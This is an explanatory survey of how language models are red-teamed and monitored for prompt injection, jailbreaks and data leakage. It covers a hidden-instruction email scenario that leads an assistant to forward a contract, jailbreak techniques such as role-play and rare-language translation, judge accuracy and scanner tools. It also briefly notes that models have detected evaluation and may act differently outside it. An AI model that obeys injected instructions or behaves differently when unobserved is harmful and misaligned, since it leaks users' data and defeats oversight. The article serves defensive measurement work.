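# Probing and monitoring language models for prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage

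## What probing and monitoring measure

Probing and monitoring measure how well a language model in use withstands attack. Probing means sending the model test attacks and recording which ones work. Monitoring means inspecting the text that enters and leaves a running system, along with the actions the model takes, and flagging whatever looks like an attack. Security researchers, government institutes and the companies that build or deploy models do one or both, mostly to look for three failures. In a prompt injection, text makes a model follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone not entitled to it.

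Numbers from probing and monitoring are uncertain measures of how much danger users are in. A tester invents the attacks in a probe, and a monitor counts only what it detects, so what either method measures can differ greatly from the attacks that occur in practice.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models do the same. The application holds a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Before the model runs, a template turns this list into a single token sequence, usually with special markers showing where a turn begins or ends. These markers are only a convention the model has learned. Two chat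 models built on the same base model can use different markers, and each would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the programmer omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message.

Outside content goes into the same sequence as the task prompt. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the basic case as an application computing $F(p \| d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the prompt that describes the task, $d$ is the data to work on, and $\|$ is string concatenation. The data can be an email, a web page or a search result, and nothing in this operation stops whoever wrote it from putting instructions in it.

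NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares prompt injection to SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In both attacks, data and instructions share a channel. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix will work. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such distinction between instructions and data to enforce. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone without them can persuade to act on their behalf.

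Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, with system messages above user messages and tool output at the bottom. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tried to measure how much of this ranking is preserved inside the model. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell which role the model assigns to each token. To make sure the classifiers learned the effect of the role tag rather than the writing style, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The parts in which the model reasons to itself registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user tags. The role the model assigned to this text therefore depended mainly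 on its style, and the tags had little effect.

That result came from one conversation on one open model, but the same group found that user-style text inside tool tags still registered mostly as user text in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) send out secrets, the attack worked 2% of the time when the text registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

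*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Even with them in place, whether a model obeys a stray instruction is a matter of probability and has to be measured, whereas an engineer can guarantee what a parameterised query will do.

### Who attacks whom

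In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's restrictions. In a direct prompt injection, the user targets the operator, the business or person who built the application and wrote its standing instructions. For example, a customer might talk a shop's chatbot out of its refund rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model will later process. This attacker may never use the application, and the victim is often the user.

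Sources differ in how they use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". NIST groups jailbreaks with direct injection under "direct prompting attacks" and notes that an indirect injection may use jailbreak techniques. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, separate the two by aim: an injection tries to override or expose the system's instructions, while a jailbreak tries to get past a safety policy and may not interfere with the application's task.

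People also can't always recognise an injection from its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should summarise that sentence rather than act on it. The same sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Counting injections therefore requires knowing what the user wanted.

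Data leakage takes four forms, with different victims:

- Training data. Anyone who can query the model may get it to reproduce text that it memorised in training, such as a private person's email address or phone number. The victims may never have used the model.
- Hidden instructions. A user extracts the operator's system prompt, which can be a trade secret or can help in planning further attacks.
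- Retrieved documents. Many applications look up passages in a document store and add them to the model's input. A user who should get only a general summary obtains the passages themselves, at the expense of whoever owns the store.
- Private data sent out by an agent. A third party plants an instruction, and the agent sends the user's own files or messages to an outsider.

The fourth form is normally the result of an indirect prompt injection, so one event can turn up in the statistics under two headings.

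### Who chooses the inputs

In probing, the tester chooses the inputs. She can look for a failure that ordinary traffic would produce once in a million messages, or would never produce until someone worked out how, and she can set up the exact conditions it needs. But her attack success rate, successes divided by attempts, applies only to the attacks she selected. In monitoring, the inputs come from real users and attackers. The operator can therefore measure how often something happens, provided that the monitor recognises it and the logs are kept, but cannot observe an attack that nobody has tried yet.

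Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, list reasons why tests before release do not make observation afterwards unnecessary. Testers work in controlled environments, which leave out most of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. Some models have detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they act differently outside it. (Rao and colleagues count any measurement after release as monitoring. But a test attack on a live product is still a probe, because a tester wrote it.)

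### How much the tester can look at

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on published defences, distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker can only send text and receive text, as any customer can. At the next, the model also returns its scores or probabilities for the possible next tokens. Two refusals with the same wording may have different scores, so the attacker can tell which attempt came closer to succeeding. With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output.

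More access does not always make an attack stronger. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks relying on such calculations are still unreliable against language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. According to NIST, an attack developed on an openly available model sometimes works on a closed one too, so a closed model does not always limit attackers to the lowest level of access. In an indirect injection, the attacker may have even less than text access to the target system, because he controls a web page or an email and need not receive any reply from the victim's assistant.

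A firm's access to a model determines which levels it can monitor. A firm that rents a model over the internet can usually log text and tool calls, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run an activation classifier, which reads the activity inside the model.

### An email with a hidden instruction

Suppose a firm gives its staff an email assistant that can read the inbox, search the firm's files and send mail. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine enquiry but also contains an instruction, which the mail program does not display, to forward a particular contract to an outside address. The assistant receives the enquiry and the hidden instruction as one text.

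A tester would stage this attack with a dummy mailbox and a dummy contract. She gives the assistant the employee's request, and a judge (the rule, model or person that decides whether a test attack succeeded) checks whether the contract went to the outside address. Because behaviour varies from run to run, she repeats the test and records, for example, that the contract was sent in 3 of 50 runs. This result applies only to that wording of the attack, that request, that set of tools and that version of the model. Chang and colleagues describe conditional injections, such as one in an invoice that takes effect only if the user asks to pay it. A tester who asks only for summaries would record no successes with that invoice, even though the attack could still work when an employee asks to pay it.

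A monitor on the input checks the stranger's message before the assistant acts on it. It can flag the hidden sentence only if it receives the raw message, because the mail program doesn't display that sentence. Even then, a flag doesn't show whether the assistant will obey. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and warns that a detector trained on the first may be responding to attack-like wording, which doesn't show that the attack controls the response. In the tester's 50 runs, a perfect input monitor would correctly raise 50 flags, and the probe correctly recorded 3 successes.

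The output monitor, which checks the reply to the employee, may find nothing wrong with the summary. It would have caught the contract's text if the assistant had pasted it into the reply, but the contract went out by another route.

A monitor on the tool call is better placed, because the call that sends the file is the harmful act. But the assistant would make the same call if the employee had asked it to forward the contract to the firm's outside lawyer. To tell the two apart, the monitor needs the employee's request, and even that may not be enough if the request was as vague as "deal with whatever came in overnight". David C advises operators to log failed tool calls as well, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and will produce failed calls along the way.

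The three monitors would not show who the stranger is, or whether he is a thief or a researcher running an unannounced test. This firm's logs would not include his rehearsals on his own account with the same product, or the copies he sent to other firms. If the hidden sentence had told the assistant to store a rule in its long-term memory and act on it the next week, the theft would happen in a later session that contained nothing linking it to the email. And if every monitor passes the message, that morning's alert log will contain no sign of the attack.

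### Possibility, effort and frequency

A test of this assistant could measure any of three things. The first is whether an outsider can steal the contract this way at all. A single success proves that it is possible, but the question stays open after any number of failures. Nasr and colleagues state that this is the kind of question they aim to answer. They give the attacker large computing resources and ask whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how hard it is.

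The second is effort, which covers how many attempts and how much skill, money and access the theft takes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, an attacker needs $1/q$ attempts on average. At a rate of 3 successes in 50, that is about 17 emails, which is little effort if nobody notices the failed ones. The tester's own budget limits how well effort can be measured, and NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate vulnerabilities open to people with more time, resources or luck than the testers had.

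The third quantity, frequency, is how often the theft happens in use. It depends on the base rate $b$, the share of incoming messages that carry such an instruction, which no probe can supply. The expected number of thefts among $N$ messages is $N \times b \times q$. With $b$ at one in 100,000 and $q$ at 6%, that is about one theft in every 1.7 million messages. Estimating $b$ requires monitoring real mail, and monitors miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages. The 6% comes from the tester's email, which differs from the stranger's. The estimate is too high if real attackers write cruder injections than the tester does, and too low if they keep adjusting theirs until one gets through.

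## How a success rate is calculated and what can distort it

The 6% for the email assistant came from 3 successes in 50 runs. The true rate could be between about 1% and 17% (the 95% confidence interval), so an attacker might need an average of 6 to 80 emails to succeed once. More runs would narrow that range, but they would not correct a judge that counts the wrong things as successes, and readers still would not know how many tries the attacker had.

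### Attempts, scenarios and tries

Suppose the tester builds 100 scenarios, each with its own hostile email, request and dummy file, and runs each one 10 times. The attack works in 30 of the 1,000 runs, spread across 12 scenarios. The success rate is 3% per attempt, but 12% per scenario if a scenario counts as a success when the attack works at least once. Researchers call both figures the "attack success rate".

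With $n$ scenarios, $k$ tries at each, and $J_{it} = 1$ when the judge counts try $t$ at scenario $i$ as a success, the two rates are

$$\text{per attempt} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{k} J_{it}, \qquad \text{per scenario, after } k \text{ tries} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le k} J_{it}.$$

The per-attempt and per-scenario rates are equal when each scenario gets one attempt ($k = 1$). As $k$ increases, the per-scenario rate can rise but not fall, so it means little unless the tester states $k$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published jailbreak success rates are the share of goals reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked.

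How fast the rate rises depends on the scenarios. If each try at a scenario succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.5\%$, the chance that at least one of $k = 200$ independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. An assistant that resists 99.5% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who can send 200 emails.

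Now suppose the attack always succeeds in 1 of 200 scenarios and never in the other 199. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but trying 200 times in each scenario succeeds in no more scenarios than trying once. The table also includes an intermediate case.

| What produces the 0.5% average | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
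| One scenario in 10 breaks 5% of the time, the rest never | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 10% |
| One scenario in 200 always breaks, the rest never | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A tester who runs each scenario once can't tell these three targets apart. If she uses the average success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$, she gets the highest rate that $k$ independent attempts per scenario could reach. The formula is concave in $p$, so differences in success rate between scenarios make the actual rate lower. To estimate the actual rate, she has to repeat each scenario and keep its results separate.

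In real models, the chance of success varies from request to request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 replies to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. Such a small increase hardly changes the average, but it makes a request much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

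In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, from five small open models. When only each model's favoured reply was counted, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3%. Over 10,000 replies, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. If every request had carried even a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer per reply, practically all of them would have produced one within 10,000 tries, so most of Olmo's risk must have come from a minority of requests. The number of tries also affected which model looked safer. Llama answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when few replies were drawn, but more after about 1,000 replies per request.

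The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the limit on replies changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rewriting the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. On the open model Vicuna-7B, rewriting succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies per request, and the story succeeded 32% of the time with one. When each attack could collect at most five replies per request, rewriting succeeded 16% of the time and the story 66%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

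The formula assumes that tries are identical and independent. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, can succeed more often than it predicts. An operator can limit the number of tries, $k$, by suspending an account after its third failed attempt, provided the attacker can't open another.

### What zero successes prove

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence:

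$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 0 successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.99%. The test has ruled out rates above about 1%, but an attack with a rate just below that would still have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The bound also depends on how the attempts were sampled and judged. If the 300 attempts were 10 runs of each of 30 scenarios, the tester has sampled only 30 scenarios, and the attack could always succeed in nearly 10% of all such scenarios. If the judge misses one success in ten, the 1% bound rises to 1.1%.

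The wording of a request can cause a much larger error. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, as different users might, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful reply often differed between wordings by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even 300 runs of the original without a harmful reply, though accurate for that wording, would have been a very poor guide to what users would get.

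### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Companies receive far more requests than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result among many thousands of requests by testing a few hundred. For each test request, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This estimate is informative even for requests that have never produced a failure. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the set of requests gets larger.

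Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests the pattern that Jones and colleagues fitted to the ten highest values in each test set:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability $Q$ of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its value. If each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, it would fall to 3.1 and then 2.0. This gives a forecast of at least 4.6% for 1 request in 10,000 and at least 13% for 1 in 100,000.

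Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models with machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across their tests of the single worst request, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the more worrying errors because they would lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than expected.

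Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%. They assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the test set, and they didn't account for attackers who adapt. The method can therefore estimate the worst result from 100,000 requests of a known kind, but not the risk from a new kind of attack.

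Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate that covers any reply the judge calls harmful. They altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, sampled $m$ replies from the altered version, and weighted each reply $x_j$ by how likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

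where $h(x_j)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs. The method requires the model's parameters, which rules it out for most outside testers of commercial products. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another estimator whose results could feed the same kind of forecast.

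To check their method, Angell and colleagues split their reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecasts matched well, but a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the requests used to test the forecasts closely resembled those used to make them. Both groups studied harmful or misaligned replies, not prompt injection. Hostile emails may not follow the same curve, so this would need to be tested.

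### What the judge counts as a success

In the email test, a simple rule can reliably check whether the contract reached the outside address. A jailbreak usually produces text, so the judge has to decide whether that text gives the attacker what he wanted. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies often counted any reply as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase.

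*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that the judges then in use rated jailbreaks as considerably more successful than humans did. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it gave a useless answer instead of refusing, and the judge counted that as a success. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal 0. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, and combines the ratings as $(s + c - 2)/8$, so a vague and unconvincing answer also scores 0. Researchers still have to choose a cut-off for success. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5, while Angell and colleagues, who used a trained version of the judge, required at least 0.75.

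Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and judged the results in three ways. One attack translated each request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a model following the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the refusal list and last by StrongREJECT. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% figure is clearly wrong. The 2.7% figure may also be wrong, because the researchers had not checked their version of the StrongREJECT judge against independent human labels.

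Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes that it counts) and $Sp$ its specificity (the share of failures that it rejects). The recorded rate is on average

$$r = Se\cdot\alpha + (1-Sp)(1-\alpha).$$

Take 1,000 attempts of which 20 really succeed, so $\alpha = 2\%$, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The judge counts 18 of the 20 successes. It also counts 49 of the 980 failures. The tester records 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%, and only about a quarter of them are real. (False alarms swamp live monitors in the same way when attacks are rare.)

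If the tester knows the judge's error rates, she can solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.85} = 2\%.$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. A recorded success rate of 6.7% implies a true rate of 0.8% if specificity is 94%, but 3.1% if it is 96%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 failed attempts labelled by hand. A recorded rate of 4% would give a negative corrected rate, which would mean that the assumed error rates don't fit this batch or that the result is mostly due to chance. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't identify which of the 67 recorded successes are real.

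Mu measured the accuracy of six judges by running them all on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It excludes refusals, and people labelled 73 of its replies as successes. Five of the judges prompt a general model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their instructions and procedure. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for this task.

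JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people most often, at 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which relies on one overall verdict from the model, reached 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successes were successes by the human labels. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench identified 55 of the 73 real successes and marked 30 failures as successes. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26% instead of the true 22%. The difference is small only because the 18 successes it missed partly offset the 30 false ones.

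The same figures imply that JADES missed 6 of the 73 successes and counted 10 of the 257 failures as successes, a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 96%. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with those error rates would report a rate of nearly 6%, and only about a third of the successes it counted would be real. The constructed example above is therefore close to how the best of the six judges would perform. Its specificity might not be higher in a test where most replies are plain refusals, since it counted 5.8% of failures as successes on JailbreakQR, which includes refusals.

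The ranking may favor JADES because the same team built JADES and JailbreakQR, and their idea of a successful jailbreak may have shaped both. However, JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which the developers of a competing judge built. Both sets are in English, so the ranking may not hold in other languages. Mu ran StrongREJECT and the other prompted judges on a substitute model, so the released versions may do better or worse.

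Errors accumulate over repeated tries as well. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes will report at least one success in 39.5% of scenarios after 50 tries each, even if no attack works. They also asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by the refusal list, compared with half when judged by StrongREJECT and about 42% in one researcher's informal reading.

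Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies per request. If their judge wrongly marked an average of one reply in 10,000 as a success, at the same rate for every request, it would mark 63% of requests as broken through those errors alone. The judge can't have erred that often on all five models, because it marked only 17.9% of requests as broken for Olmo-3-7B. But such errors could account for part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, if that model's failed answers were harder to judge.

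### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of something beyond the test, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for future patients. They argue that comparing success rates is meaningful if the quantities being estimated are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each recorded rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

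Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is an earlier study of Llama 2 13B. It reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the sampling settings and 31% for one that computes a suffix to add to the request. The first figure is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies was a success, while the second is based on one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

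Researchers also tested how much a jailbreak adds to simple repetition. They tried 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks with about the same number of tries, the best reached 88% on that model and most stayed below 60%. The judges were different, so the gap between the two results is approximate. A researcher who compares 50 tries of a jailbreak with one try of a plain request will credit the jailbreak with gains that come from repetition.

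A comparison of success rates can be invalid even when the same judge scores every system. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge records 46% for one system, where most of its mistakes are missed successes, and 60% for the other, where most are false successes. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model acting as judge put it at 64% and 36%.

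A success rate can also mislead if the list of "harmful" requests includes harmless ones. Some of the 160 requests in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks were innocent, such as one asking how adult performers manage their online presence. The comparison reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, which it said OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were allowed.

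One proposal is that testers should define exactly what a rate estimates by specifying a success criterion, the attacker's conditions and a distribution of goals, meaning the population from which the harmful requests come. If that population is the harmful requests real users send, a higher rate for fraud than for hate speech shows that the product complies more often with the fraud requests it receives than with the hate speech requests. If researchers wrote the requests, the fraud ones may just have been easier to succeed with.

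### What a published rate has to state

Nguyen and colleagues give a checklist for anyone who wants to reproduce a test, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend what to define before running one. Drawing on both and on the arithmetic above, a reader needs the following facts about each of two rates before comparing them:

- What counted as a success, such as a missing refusal, a useful harmful answer or a completed action, and the cut-off if the judge gives a score.
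- Which judge decided, in which version, and its sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled replies from each model and each attack in the comparison. If the attacker used the same judge to choose its attempts, the report should say so.
- Where the scenarios came from, how many there were, and why complying with them would be a failure.
- The exact target, with its model version, standing instructions, tools, sampling settings and any monitors that were running.
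- What the attacker knew and could access, and whether the attack changed in response to failures.
- The number of tries per scenario, the rule for stopping, and what the attacker spent on other models or computation.
- Whether the percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios, with the counts for each scenario, so that a reader can see whether a few of them produced most of the successes.
- The result of sending the plain request, with no attack, the same number of times. For an indirect injection, the equivalent is the same task with a harmless email.
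- The raw counts and a confidence interval, and how much the rate moved when the tester repeated the whole experiment.

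## Vulnerability scanners and fixed test sets

A vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a stored collection of attacks to a model, judges the replies and reports the percentage of attacks that succeed. Most of the attacks belong to a fixed test set, a list written in advance and sent unchanged to every model. An operator can therefore run thousands of attacks without writing any, but the percentage depends heavily on which attacks and which judge the scanner includes.

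### How garak runs a scan

garak is a free scanner from the chip company Nvidia. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending out packets and analysing the responses. A scan goes through five steps:

1. A connector passes text to the target and collects the reply. In version 0.15.0, garak can load an open model, call a commercial one through its developer's interface, or send requests to any web address that answers in plain text or JSON. The last option lets a tester scan a finished application.
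2. A probe module supplies the attack texts. (garak calls the module itself a "probe", although one module can send thousands of test inputs.) Each module looks for one kind of failure, such as writing malware or obeying instructions in an unusual text encoding. A few look for leaked training data.
3. An optional rewriting step changes the attack texts before they go out, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. A default run skips this step.
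4. A detector, which is garak's judge, gives each reply a score between 0 and 1.
5. The program writes a log of every prompt and reply, a separate log of the successful attacks, and a summary that opens in a web browser.

Detectors vary widely in what they check. In one well-known family of jailbreaks, the attacker tells the model to play a character who has no rules, and the detector searches the reply for the character's name or a similar marker. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a detector of this type recognises a single known failure and doesn't generalise. Other detectors are trained classifiers. The detector for invented software packages looks up each package name in a public index to check whether the package exists.

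### One scan with made-up numbers

Suppose the tester scans the firm's email assistant with one module of 40 prompts. By default garak sends each prompt five times, so the assistant produces 200 replies. (The project's download page still gives the default as ten.) The detector scores 18 replies at 0.5 or higher, the default threshold for a hit. These hits come from six of the prompts, with three hits each.

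garak marks the module as failed, because one hit is enough, and prints a pooled success rate of 18/200, or 9%. garak's *Reporting* page warns that this figure understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The program therefore also calculates hit@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. With $m$ prompts, $n$ replies to each and $c_i$ hits for prompt $i$, the formula is

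$$\text{hit@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Here hit@1 is 9%, the same as the pooled rate. If two of the five replies to a vulnerable prompt are drawn at random, at least one is a hit 90% of the time, so hit@2 is 13.5%. Hit@5 is 15%, because 6 of the 40 prompts succeeded at least once. The formula can't go beyond the five replies collected, so the scan gives no direct estimate for someone who can send 200 emails.

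garak adds a confidence interval by resampling the results. Resampling the 200 replies as if they were independent gives an interval of about 5% to 13%. But six prompts produced every hit, and resampling whole prompts widens the interval to roughly 3% to 16%. garak also adjusts the interval for the detector's error rates if it has them, and otherwise assumes a perfect detector. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page, the project has not measured all of its detectors. If this one wrongly flagged 5% of failed attacks, about 10 hits would appear even if no attack worked.

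The last figure is relative to other models. garak's *Calibration* page describes a reference set of recent models of different sizes, with at most two from any provider. Suppose their replies pass the module 85% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The assistant's 91% is one standard deviation above that average, a Z-score of +1. garak turns both the absolute and the relative result into grades from 1 (worst) to 5, and a group of modules gets the grade of its worst member. A target can earn a good relative score on a test that most models do badly on. This assistant scored above average even though about one prompt in seven got through.

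Before reporting any of these numbers, the tester should read the 18 hits and a sample of the passes. She will have to open the log because, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), the web report doesn't show individual failures.

### Conversations steered by a second model

PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, can attack through a conversation instead of a stored text. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) describe how an early version did this in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. The tester gives an attacking model a goal, such as getting the target to write a program that records keystrokes. The attacking model sends an opening message. A judge model reads the target's reply and decides whether the attack has succeeded and, if not, whether to continue. The attacking model then writes its next message based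 on the conversation so far. The loop runs until the judge declares success or the conversation reaches a limit.

This method can find failures that no stored text would produce, but its results are harder to reproduce. The attacking model may write different messages each time, so a higher success rate after an update may come from a change in the target or from chance differences in those messages. The judge's errors also accumulate over a conversation, because the judge gives a verdict after every reply and a single false success ends the conversation.

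The two tools differ in emphasis. garak includes a prototype module in which a small model reacts to the target's replies and tries to draw out toxic text, and PyRIT can also send single messages. *AMT-X* (2026) criticises both for relying on one general-purpose judge. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) complains that PyRIT also demands more of its operator, who has to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine the components that transform the text. The paper promotes an AI agent to do this work instead.

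### Four scanners on the same models

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners on four models with about 5,000 prompts in total. Besides garak and PyRIT, they used Giskard, which tailors many of its attacks to a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on code. These are the success rates each scanner reported for its own jailbreaks:

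| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT (single messages) | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 8% to 55% depending on the scanner, and the order of the models changes too. Command R ranks weakest on three scanners but second strongest on PyRIT, while GPT-4o ranks strongest on Giskard and third on CyberSecEval. Llama 3 8B is the most consistent, ranking first or second on every scanner. A firm choosing between the other three models could have reached a different decision with a different scanner.

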